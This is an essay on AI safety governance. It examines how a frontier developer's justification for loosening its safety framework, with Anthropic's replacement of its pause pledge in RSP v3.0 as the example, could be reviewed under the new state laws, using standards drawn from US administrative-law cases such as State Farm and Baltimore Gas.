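# Who could review a frontier AI developer's justification for changing its safety commitments, and how strictly

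## What there is to review: the duty to justify a changed safety framework

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is a published document that explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar documents.

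In a safety framework, a developer promises to put matching safeguards in place if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developer chooses the dangerous capabilities, the tests and the safeguards, and it can change any of them because it wrote the framework.

Developers can have ordinary reasons to loosen a safety framework. They write these frameworks before they have built the models that the later parts cover, so a threshold may turn out to be badly drawn, or a safeguard may cost far more than anyone expected. A rival may skip the same precautions and pull ahead. Some safeguards delay a product that the company wants to sell. All of these motives can produce the same edit. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after its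 three-month deadline, and explains that its October 2024 policy extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That may well be a sensible correction, but a company that found its own deadline a nuisance would make the same change, and nobody reading only the edited text can tell which happened.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish their reasons for any material change to their safety frameworks, which gives outsiders something to review. The laws are much less clear about who should review those reasons or what would make them inadequate.

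### California's rule

The California law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 1, 2026. Its rules on frameworks sit in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and most of them bind only a "large frontier developer". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, that means a developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten things:

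1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
3. applying mitigations in light of those tests
4. reviewing the tests and the mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
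6. revisiting and updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself internally so that all this actually happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

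The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which closely follows the California text, defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly shows that SB 53 makes the same exceptions as the Illinois act, such as for information that anyone could find elsewhere, and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

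All ten items require the developer to describe its approach. The section sets no minimum level of safety for that approach, so a developer with weak thresholds can comply by describing them and sticking to them.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". That clause is the entire duty to justify a change. It matters because a developer bound by its own framework can always escape a rule by rewriting it, and section 22757.12 places no other limit on rewrites.

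A developer may redact the documents it publishes under the section, including the justification, where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what sort of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. During that time, a reviewer with the power to demand the full justification could read it. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the developer's management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

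### What the rule leaves open

Section 22757.12 does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to decide whether it owes anyone an explanation for a change. Several small revisions to Anthropic's policy in 2026 show why this can be hard to judge, whether or not they count as material under the statute. In April, by Anthropic's own account, it clarified its definition of one capability threshold without significantly changing the substance. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A threshold revised for that purpose could be stricter or looser than the old one, and to work out which, a reader would have to compare the texts closely and know something about weapons development. By July 8, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

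The section also sets no standard of quality for the justification. The developer does not have to cite evidence, discuss alternatives, answer objections or show that risk will stay as low as before. A single sentence saying that the company's thinking has evolved would be a poor justification, but the section doesn't appear to rule it out. The ban on misleading statements doesn't set a standard of quality either, since a truthful reason can still be weak.

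The 30 days appear to run from the modification, so a developer could relax a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish its reasons four weeks later. One could argue that the old version stays binding until the new one is public, because the developer must comply with a framework that it has published. The section does not settle the question.

New York and Illinois copied the duty almost word for word, including its gaps. New York's version, *General Business Law Section 1421*, is part of the state's RAISE Act and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It differs mainly in requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act requires frameworks from 2028,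 along with a yearly independent audit of compliance. A bill now before New York's legislature, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have a state office write minimum standards for frameworks, which might eventually provide a firmer basis for judging a justification.

### The example: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best-known loosening so far took effect on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0.

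Anthropic's old policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), began with a general pledge "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The policy named capability thresholds and tied each to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard. ASL-3, for example, was meant to stop terrorists and criminals, but not states, from misusing a model or stealing its weights. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If it then could not put the safeguards in place at once, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. Meanwhile, for any new model of equal or greater capability, it would "pause training until" it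 had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard.

The pledge's detailed pause clause covered only the ASL-3 security standard, and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards by May 2025. It had left the later levels largely undefined, so for more dangerous models the pledge rested on its general wording. In the 2023 original, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly" required a temporary pause. A footnote also contained an escape clause. If another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own addition to the danger would then be small. In that case it would publicly acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

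Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps the thresholds but splits the responses to them into two groups. In its central table, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the next lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
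|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights, and a pause in training comparable or stronger models | Delay in two situations only: Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or all relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment, at the threshold where AI dramatically speeds up AI research | A recommendation to the industry |
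| If competitors skip safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, under a footnote | The case around which Anthropic designed the policy |
| Reporting on risk | Summaries of its assessments when it deploys a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals |
| Publishing a policy change | Before the change takes effect | On or before the effective date |

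Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and committed to maintaining them. In version 3.1, it added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

Its main reason is a collective action problem. The company argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one stops to build safeguards while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

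In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also explains what had gone wrong with the old design. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, they now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models exist. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. The safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that its top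 security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or even a pause.

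Critics have objected both to the new policy and to how Anthropic presented the old one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with "reasonable-to-us arguments". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, answers in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said that it might. He grants that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to the mast. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way.

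Williams and Freund take a middle position. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge to pause would have drawn scrutiny that a pessimistic Risk Report will not. They worry that other companies will loosen their own frameworks without adopting the extra reporting. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and that if the problem is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation. But they believe the collective action problem is real, they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather the company be candid about its constraints than make a commitment it would not keep.

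California's duty may not have applied to any of this. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) named a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as the company's framework under SB 53, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the compliance framework did not change materially in February, Anthropic owed no statutory justification and gave its reasons voluntarily. It seems a developer can easily avoid the duty by keeping its firmer promises in a voluntary document and withdrawing them there. The same post praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Still, the February texts are the fullest example of a justification to date, and a reviewer of a statutory one would face much the same material.

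### Four kinds of claim

A justification like Anthropic's mixes several kinds of statement, and they call for different things from whoever checks them.

Some are claims about what the developer did. Anthropic says that it activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, built classifiers to block dangerous content, and supported the laboratory trial. These are fairly straightforward matters of fact. Someone with access to the company's files and staff could verify them without being an expert in AI, but someone with only the published post could not.

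Claims about what the evidence shows are harder to review. One is that the biology tests support neither a strong case for low risk nor one for high risk. To check this, a reviewer needs the test results and enough skill to interpret them. For the RAND citation, the question is relevance. Anyone can look up whether RAND called SL5 impossible, but the recommendations in version 3.0 are mostly for security around SL4, one level down, and a reviewer would want to know how the finding about SL5 bears on them. There may be a good answer, since version 2.2 had already warned that its highest threshold might need more than the security standard it named.

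The argument for version 3.0 depends mainly on predictions that, if Anthropic paused, rivals would carry on with weaker protections and the world would be less safe as a result. Nobody has tested these predictions. A reviewer can ask how the company estimated what its competitors would do, and whether it considered that a pause might shock governments into acting. But no existing document shows whether the predictions are right, and two well-informed people could still disagree after reading everything.

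The remaining question is which risks are worth taking. In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to explaining in each Risk Report whether it believes the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits". This is a value judgment that data can inform but not settle, and it concerns dangers that fall largely on people outside the company. Specialists in model evaluation have no special authority to make it, and it is fair to ask whether the developer does.

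Version 3.0 makes a similar distinction in its list of what a Risk Report contains. It separates factual information from risk analysis, and within the analysis it lists the weighing of risks against benefits as a separate item. In practice, one sentence can contain both kinds of claim. When Anthropic writes that it could implement ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", it makes a claim about its finances and, by calling the costs "reasonable", a claim about how much safety is worth. A reviewer who treats the whole sentence as technical will not examine the second claim.

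### What makes up a review

Any review of such a document has four elements, and a proposal that leaves one of them blank is hard to assess.

A person or body other than the author must review the justification, and candidates differ in what they understand, whom they answer to and who pays them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the company's policy, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company describes as external. Version 3.0 of the policy provides for outside experts to comment on Risk Reports, but their remit does not include changes to the policy as such.

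The reviewer also needs a record, meaning the documents and evidence used to judge the decision. The record could be as narrow as the published justification with its redactions, or broad enough to include test results, internal memos, dissenting opinions from staff and drafts the company rejected. Its scope largely determines which of the four kinds of claim the reviewer can check.

A reviewer's strictness, which lawyers call the standard of review, is how bad a justification has to be before the reviewer rejects it. A lenient reviewer might accept any reason that is not absurd. A demanding one might insist that the developer had looked at the relevant evidence and explained how it led to its conclusion. The most demanding would decide the matter afresh. A reviewer need not be as strict about a forecast of how rivals will behave as about a date in May 2025, or the reverse.

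The last element is the remedy, meaning what happens if the reviewer rejects the justification. The reviewer might send it back for a better explanation, publish a dissent, impose a fine, or restore the old framework until the developer justifies the change. These remedies differ greatly in force, and timing also limits them. If the developer has already trained a model that the old framework would have stopped, restoring that framework does not undo the training.

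## How strict review can be: from hard look to Baltimore Gas

American judges have decades of practice in reviewing technical decisions made by experts. Federal agencies decide how much ozone people can safely breathe, how cars should protect their occupants and how to account for the risks of nuclear waste, and people who dislike the result can often sue. The judges are lawyers who lack the expertise of the agencies' scientists and engineers, so Congress and the courts have set rules on how bad a decision must be before a judge may overturn it.

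Those rules apply to government agencies, not to frontier developers that change their safety frameworks. But they are probably the most fully developed answer to how strictly a generalist should judge a specialist, and a reviewer of AI developers could borrow them even if it wasn't a court.

### Four standards of review

Anthropic, for example, changed its testing schedule from every three months to every six so that staff would not have to rush. A reviewer could ask four different questions about this change.

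The strictest question a reviewer can ask is whether six months is the right interval. A reviewer who decides this afresh, or *de novo*, gives the company's answer no weight and rejects the change if another interval would be better. To do that well, the reviewer would need to know how quickly models gain dangerous abilities and how long good tests take.

A reviewer applying the substantial evidence standard would instead ask whether the company's files contain enough evidence to support its findings. The federal Administrative Procedure Act (APA) applies this standard to decisions that agencies reach through formal hearings. The evidence only has to be good enough that a reasonable person could accept it, so the reviewer could think the company was probably wrong and still let the change stand. The change would fail if the files contained no evidence that the three-month deadline had ever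 made the tests worse.

For most other agency decisions, the APA requires courts to overturn whatever is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Under this standard, decisions usually fail because their reasoning is flawed. The reviewer would ask whether the company considered what a model might become capable of in the extra three months, and whether it explained why less hurried tests were worth the wait. Hard-look review is a demanding version of this standard.

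Courts use the most lenient standard, rational basis, when someone challenges an ordinary law as unconstitutional. The court upholds the law if any legitimate reason could support it, even one the legislature never considered and the judge came up with. Almost any change to a developer's testing schedule would pass under this standard.

These steps are less distinct in practice. When the only dispute is whether the facts support a decision, judges often treat the substantial evidence and arbitrary-and-capricious standards as the same. Courts in the European Union use a different test, manifest error, for complex technical assessments. The arbitrary-and-capricious standard can itself be applied strictly or leniently. The Supreme Court decided two cases under it in June 1983, and lawyers still cite one to argue for close scrutiny of an agency and the other to argue for deference.

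### The airbag case

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. The two kinds were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which stay attached to the door and close around the passenger. In 1977, after years of delays and reversals, the department ordered carmakers to install one or the other, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. Its safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

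In 1981, under a new president and with the car industry in difficulty, NHTSA withdrew the requirement before it took effect. It did so because carmakers' plans had changed, not because it had changed its mind about the technology. NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%, but they now planned to put belts in about 99%, and most of those belts would be easy to detach and leave detached. The agency concluded that it could no longer predict much of an increase in belt use, that about $1 billion was too much to spend on such a doubtful benefit, and that an expensive failure might turn the public against safety rules. Insurers sued to challenge the withdrawal.

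In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, first had to decide how strictly to review an agency's withdrawal of a rule. The carmakers argued that withdrawing a rule is like never having made it, so courts should review the decision only minimally. White replied that an agency's settled policy represents its informed judgment about how to carry out the law, and that the agency must give reasons for abandoning it. He also rejected the Transportation Department's argument that arbitrary-and-capricious review is no stricter than rational basis review, because an agency does not deserve the same presumption in its favor as Congress. But he disagreed with the D.C. Circuit too, which had demanded unusually strong reasons because it believed that Congress favored passive restraints. In his view, the standard is the same whether an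 agency tightens a rule or loosens it.

He then listed what normally makes a decision arbitrary. The agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider
- "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem"
- gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence it had
- reached a conclusion so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it

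The agency must also show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The court may not supply a reason the agency did not give, or accept one that lawyers produce after the case has begun. But the court must not substitute its own judgment for the agency's, and it should tolerate an unclear explanation if it can still follow the agency's reasoning.

NHTSA failed most plainly on airbags, and all nine justices agreed. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious response was to require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective, yet its statement contained not one sentence about that option. The industry's lawyers told the Court that airbags might not suit small cars and that the public might dislike them, but NHTSA had never given those reasons, so the Court did not accept them. White wrote that agencies do not have to consider every imaginable alternative,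 but this one was already part of the rule that NHTSA was rescinding.

The justices split 5–4 over the detachable belts. In surveys, drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits with ordinary belts wore them 34% of the time, against 84% for those with automatic belts, and a similar gap appeared among owners of Chevrolet Chevettes. NHTSA thought these figures were weak evidence about the whole country, because many of the cars would not start unless the belt was fastened and their buyers were not typical. White deferred to that judgment as the kind on which courts should be "most hesitant to intrude". But he objected that NHTSA had overlooked inertia. An ordinary belt needs fastening on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Between 20% and 50% of drivers already wore belts some of the time, so there was reason to expect that many of them would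 end up wearing automatic belts all the time. NHTSA might have had reasons to reject this argument, but it had to state them.

The agency had defended its decision by citing "substantial uncertainty" about the benefits. White accepted that an agency may withdraw a rule because of serious uncertainty, but it must explain the evidence it has rather than just recite the phrase. It should also generally say why it is acting without first looking for more evidence. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought NHTSA's explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. He added that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one.

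The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering anyone to install passive restraints. According to a later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation then adopted a new rule that phased them in over four years from September 1986. It seems that asking only for better reasons can lead to a different decision.

A reviewer applying this test to Anthropic's February 2026 change would find much that NHTSA's statement lacked. Anthropic described the problems with its biology tests and explained why it could not wait for better ones. The reviewer would then look for an obvious alternative that Anthropic had failed to address, as NHTSA had failed to address requiring airbags. One candidate is the old policy's escape clause about competitors, which covered much the same situation that the company now cites for dropping its wider pledge. The reviewer would ask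 why that clause was not enough.

### The nuclear waste case

On June 6, 1983, eighteen days before the airbag decision, the same Court had reviewed a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decision much less strictly. That case arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study and disclose the environmental effects of major actions but does not require them to choose the cleanest option.

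Before it licensed a nuclear plant, the NRC had to consider the effects of making the plant's fuel and disposing of its waste. Those effects are much the same for every plant, so the commission worked them out once and put them in Table S-3, which lists the resources used and pollutants released to support a year's operation of a typical reactor. The boards that licensed individual plants then used the table's figures.

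The commission expected the country to seal its most dangerous waste in a salt formation several hundred meters underground for long-term storage, and it assumed that nothing would escape. It conceded that this "zero-release" assumption was uncertain, since water might get in through a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging. It considered such events unlikely and called the evidence that a suitable site existed "tentative but favorable". It added that the table was pessimistic elsewhere, because it assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would leak out before the repository was sealed.

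The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the table, and a divided D.C. Circuit sided with the group in 1982. The court reasoned that if the zero was a finding that storage posed no significant risk, it was plainly mistaken, since the commission itself had described the uncertainty. The court also reasoned that if the zero was only a way to keep the question from the licensing boards, it violated NEPA, because the uncertainty could then never count against any plant.

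The Supreme Court reversed by 8–0, with one justice not taking part. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983), in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, found that the commission had considered the uncertainties, disclosed them, and concluded that they were too small to change the outcome for any one plant. NEPA allowed it to settle such a question once for all plants. Three things persuaded her that the zero was not arbitrary:

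1. It had a limited purpose. The commission was estimating impacts for use in licensing, and separate programs would choose the disposal method and the site.
2. It was a single line in a table that, taken as a whole, overstated the harm.
3. The commission was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science". For that kind of determination, as opposed to simple findings of fact, a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

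The third is far more famous than the others, and lawyers often quote it alone. But nobody in the case seriously disputed the NRC's prediction that the country would probably learn to store waste without leaks. NRDC had not challenged it, and the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on it. The parties argued about what the NRC could do with the prediction while it was still uncertain. Because O'Connor never had to choose between rival groups of experts, the case is weaker support than it looks for accepting a forecast that other experts dispute.

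### How the two cases fit together

O'Connor and White applied the same test in the two decisions, asking whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected its facts to its choice. The outcomes differed because the NRC had written pages about how its assumption could be wrong, while NHTSA had written nothing about airbags. They did not differ because the Court trusted one agency's experts more. When NHTSA did exercise technical judgment, on what the Rabbit and Chevette surveys could prove, White deferred to it much as O'Connor deferred to the NRC.

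So an expert gets wide latitude in drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence, but much less in choosing what to discuss. Law professor Jonathan Adler reads the cases this way in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (2021). Some scholars call the *Baltimore Gas* approach "super-deference", and Adler collects examples of its limits.

In one case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tightened its limit on ground-level ozone. Critics submitted studies suggesting that this ozone blocks some ultraviolet light, so reducing it might cause more skin cancers and cataracts. The EPA decided that it did not have to consider a pollutant's benefits and gave the studies no weight. The D.C. Circuit rejected this position in 1999 because the Clean Air Act told the agency to consider "all identifiable effects". The EPA then examined the studies, concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify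 a looser limit, and kept the same one. This time it won in court, and Adler observes that it would probably have won at the outset had it made that argument then.

In another case, from 1994, the EPA had classed an industrial chemical as high-risk using a model that treated it as a gas, although it is a solid at the temperatures in question. The court was willing to let the agency trade some accuracy for speed, but it would not accept a model that bore "no rational relationship" to how the substance behaves.

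Some critics think super-deference lets through too much. Adler cites one who called it "no look" review, though he thinks most people would consider that an exaggeration. His own, narrower complaint is that courts should not defer in this way when an agency's action restricts constitutional rights. A broader worry is that deference to science rewards people for describing their policy choices as science. *Baltimore Gas* is itself open to this objection, because O'Connor defers to the zero-release assumption as a scientific prediction and, about two pages later, calls it "a policy judgment". NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky complained that the commission was using a table of numbers to hide its answer to the basic question of whether to license reactors at all before solving the waste problem.

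The same difficulty would come up with a developer's justification. Anthropic's reading of its biology tests is close to what O'Connor had in mind, since it is a hard technical inference by people who know the subject. Its claim that rivals would carry on if it paused is also a prediction, but about companies and governments. Anthropic's staff may follow their competitors closely, but expertise in training language models doesn't obviously help them forecast what a government would do after one of its leading AI companies stopped work. A reviewer could therefore defer heavily to Anthropic's reading of the tests without deferring to its forecast.

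### When a decision-maker changes its mind

The laws in California, New York and Illinois require a justification only when a developer changes its framework. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox* (2009) is the leading case on whether a change requires better reasons than a fresh decision would.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated a single swear word on live television. It dropped that policy and then found that Fox had broken the indecency rules when Cher and Nicole Richie swore during two awards shows. An appeals court overturned the decision, saying the FCC had to explain why its reasons for the old policy no longer held and why the new policy served the law at least as well.

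That was too much to ask, in the majority's view. An agency that reverses itself must show that it knows it is doing so. It cannot depart from a policy silently or ignore a rule that is still on the books. It must also give good reasons for the new policy. But it need not prove that those reasons are better than the old ones. The majority made two exceptions, for which an agency has to explain more:

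- its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the ones behind the old policy
- people have relied on the old policy in serious ways

Either exception could matter for an AI developer. If a company once published findings that a capability was dangerous and now relaxes the threshold because it believes otherwise, it would have to address the old findings openly. Reliance is harder to show. Some people may have joined Anthropic, or decided that regulation was less urgent, because they believed its pledge to pause, but the company would answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

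In *Fox*, the U.S. Supreme Court also distinguished data that an agency cannot get from data that it could easily get but failed to collect. The appeals court had faulted the FCC for offering no proof that a stray swear word harms children. The Supreme Court replied that nobody could run a study that deliberately exposed some children to indecent broadcasts and shielded others, and that it is unreasonable to insist on "obtaining the unobtainable". Its example of the second kind was the airbag case. A reviewer could sort the claims in a safety framework the same way. A developer can test how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work, even if the trial is slow and expensive. It cannot run an experiment on how the world would respond to its own pause, so for that claim a reviewer could reasonably accept an argument without data, provided that the developer had made one.

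### What the recent cases changed

The Supreme Court has changed a good deal of administrative law since 2024, but it has kept the basic requirement that agencies give reasons for their decisions.

The largest change came in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended judges' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, but they still defer when the law gives the agency a choice. They then ask whether the agency's action "was reasonable and reasonably explained", as SCOTUSblog reports from a later case. If courts treated a developer the same way, they would decide for themselves what "material modification" means but give the company some latitude in its reasons for making one.

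In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), decided a day before *Loper Bright*, the Court voted 5–4 to put an air-pollution plan on hold. The EPA had designed the plan for a group of states, and commenters had asked whether its requirements would still make sense if some of those states dropped out. The majority thought the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. The subject was highly technical, but the objection was the same as in the NHTSA case, that the agency had not dealt with an important point someone had raised.

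Agencies did better at the Supreme Court in 2025. An appeals court had found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which refused to authorize some flavored e-cigarettes, had misled the makers about what evidence it wanted. All nine justices disagreed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. They also told the appeals court to reconsider whether the FDA's failure to look at the companies' marketing plans was a harmless error, because that court had used the wrong test. One line in the opinion, highlighted in the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), narrows *Fox* by stating that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". A reviewer might likewise decide that merely expecting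 a developer to keep its promise is not a serious reliance interest.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) goes furthest toward deference. The D.C. Circuit had faulted a federal board for approving a Utah railway without studying the effects of other projects upstream and downstream of the line. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, and held that courts owe agencies "substantial" deference in cases under the National Environmental Policy Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion, quoted by Mondaq, criticized lower courts for "overly intrusive (and unpredictable) review". The opinion also treats *Baltimore Gas* as "black-letter administrative law", according to *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025) by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favors limits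 on regulators.

It is unclear how new this deference is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) suggests that the Court may have clarified the standard, modified it or invented a new one. It also reports that three justices reached the same result without the deference, so the railway would have won either way.

A developer's lawyers would want to rely on *Seven County*. Kavanaugh based the deference on NEPA being procedural. The statute requires an agency to produce an adequate report but leaves it free to decide that other things matter more than the environment. California's law is also procedural, in that it sets no minimum level of safety. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because an agency that has met its duties under NEPA still has to obey the statute that gave it power over railways or reactors. A developer that has published its justification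 may face no further legal test of whether its new safeguards are good enough.

### How courts behave in practice

Even under the same standard, how strictly judges review an agency's decision can vary with the party of the president who appointed them. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein examined how federal appeals judges voted in challenges to EPA and National Labor Relations Board decisions. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were much more likely to strike down conservative decisions than liberal ones, and Republican appointees did the opposite. The pattern was stronger when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Miles and Sunstein took the results as a reason to consider softening hard-look review, though they did not think politics explained every vote.

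The hard look standard has a serious problem when applied to AI developers, because whether a company overlooked an "important aspect" of a risk depends partly on what the reviewer considers important. A reviewer who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people will find omissions in a justification that seems complete to one who thinks the danger is hype.

*Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (Fisher, Pascual and Wagner, 2015) is more encouraging. It covers every court decision on scientific challenges to the EPA's national air-quality standards, going back to the 1970s. In the early cases, judges insisted on reviewing the science but admitted that they had no framework for doing so. Over the following decades, the EPA developed more rigorous methods and began to explain in advance how it would weigh different kinds of evidence. The judges then held the agency to those methods,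 and their review became more coherent and more searching. Fisher and colleagues call the courts a "necessary irritant" that pushed the agency toward better decisions, which in turn gave the courts a firmer basis for review.

They describe the findings as preliminary, and they chose the air-quality program because it was probably a best case, with respected scientists and an unusually careful process. One of the three also worked for the EPA. They read opinions closely but did not estimate how often challenges succeed, so their study doesn't refute Miles and Sunstein. Judges could be holding the EPA to its own methods and still be quicker to find fault with rules they dislike.

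Even so, the study suggests how a reviewer with little scientific training could do useful work on a safety framework. California already requires developers to describe any criteria that would trigger an update. If a company wrote down beforehand what evidence would lead it to relax a threshold, a reviewer could later check whether that evidence had appeared. That would take much less expertise than deciding where the threshold should be. But a company that expected strict review might write vaguer criteria.

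### Does deference carry over to a company?

A developer that wanted lenient review would probably start with *Baltimore Gas*. Like the NRC in that case, the developer makes predictions at the frontiers of science, often about systems that nobody outside the company has used. It could argue that if judges defer to the NRC on salt formations, reviewers should defer to Anthropic or OpenAI on language models.

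Expertise is only one reason judges defer to agencies. Adler also lists the need to adapt as the science changes, the overlap between scientific and policy judgments, and the fact that Congress gave the decision to the agency. In the cases themselves, courts also give weight to how the agency went about its work.

| Reason to defer | Federal agency | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Congress gave it the decision | No legislature gave it authority over public risk; the state laws leave it to choose its own thresholds |
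| Public duty | Must pursue the goals in its statute | Writes its own goals, and has investors and customers to satisfy |
| Open procedure | Usually publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers the important ones | May decide in private and explain afterward |
| Record | Compiles the material behind its decision for the court | Must keep the unredacted justification for five years, but California's section does not tell it to assemble the evidence behind it |
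| Expertise | Specialist staff with long experience | Specialist staff, who may know more about their own models than any agency does |

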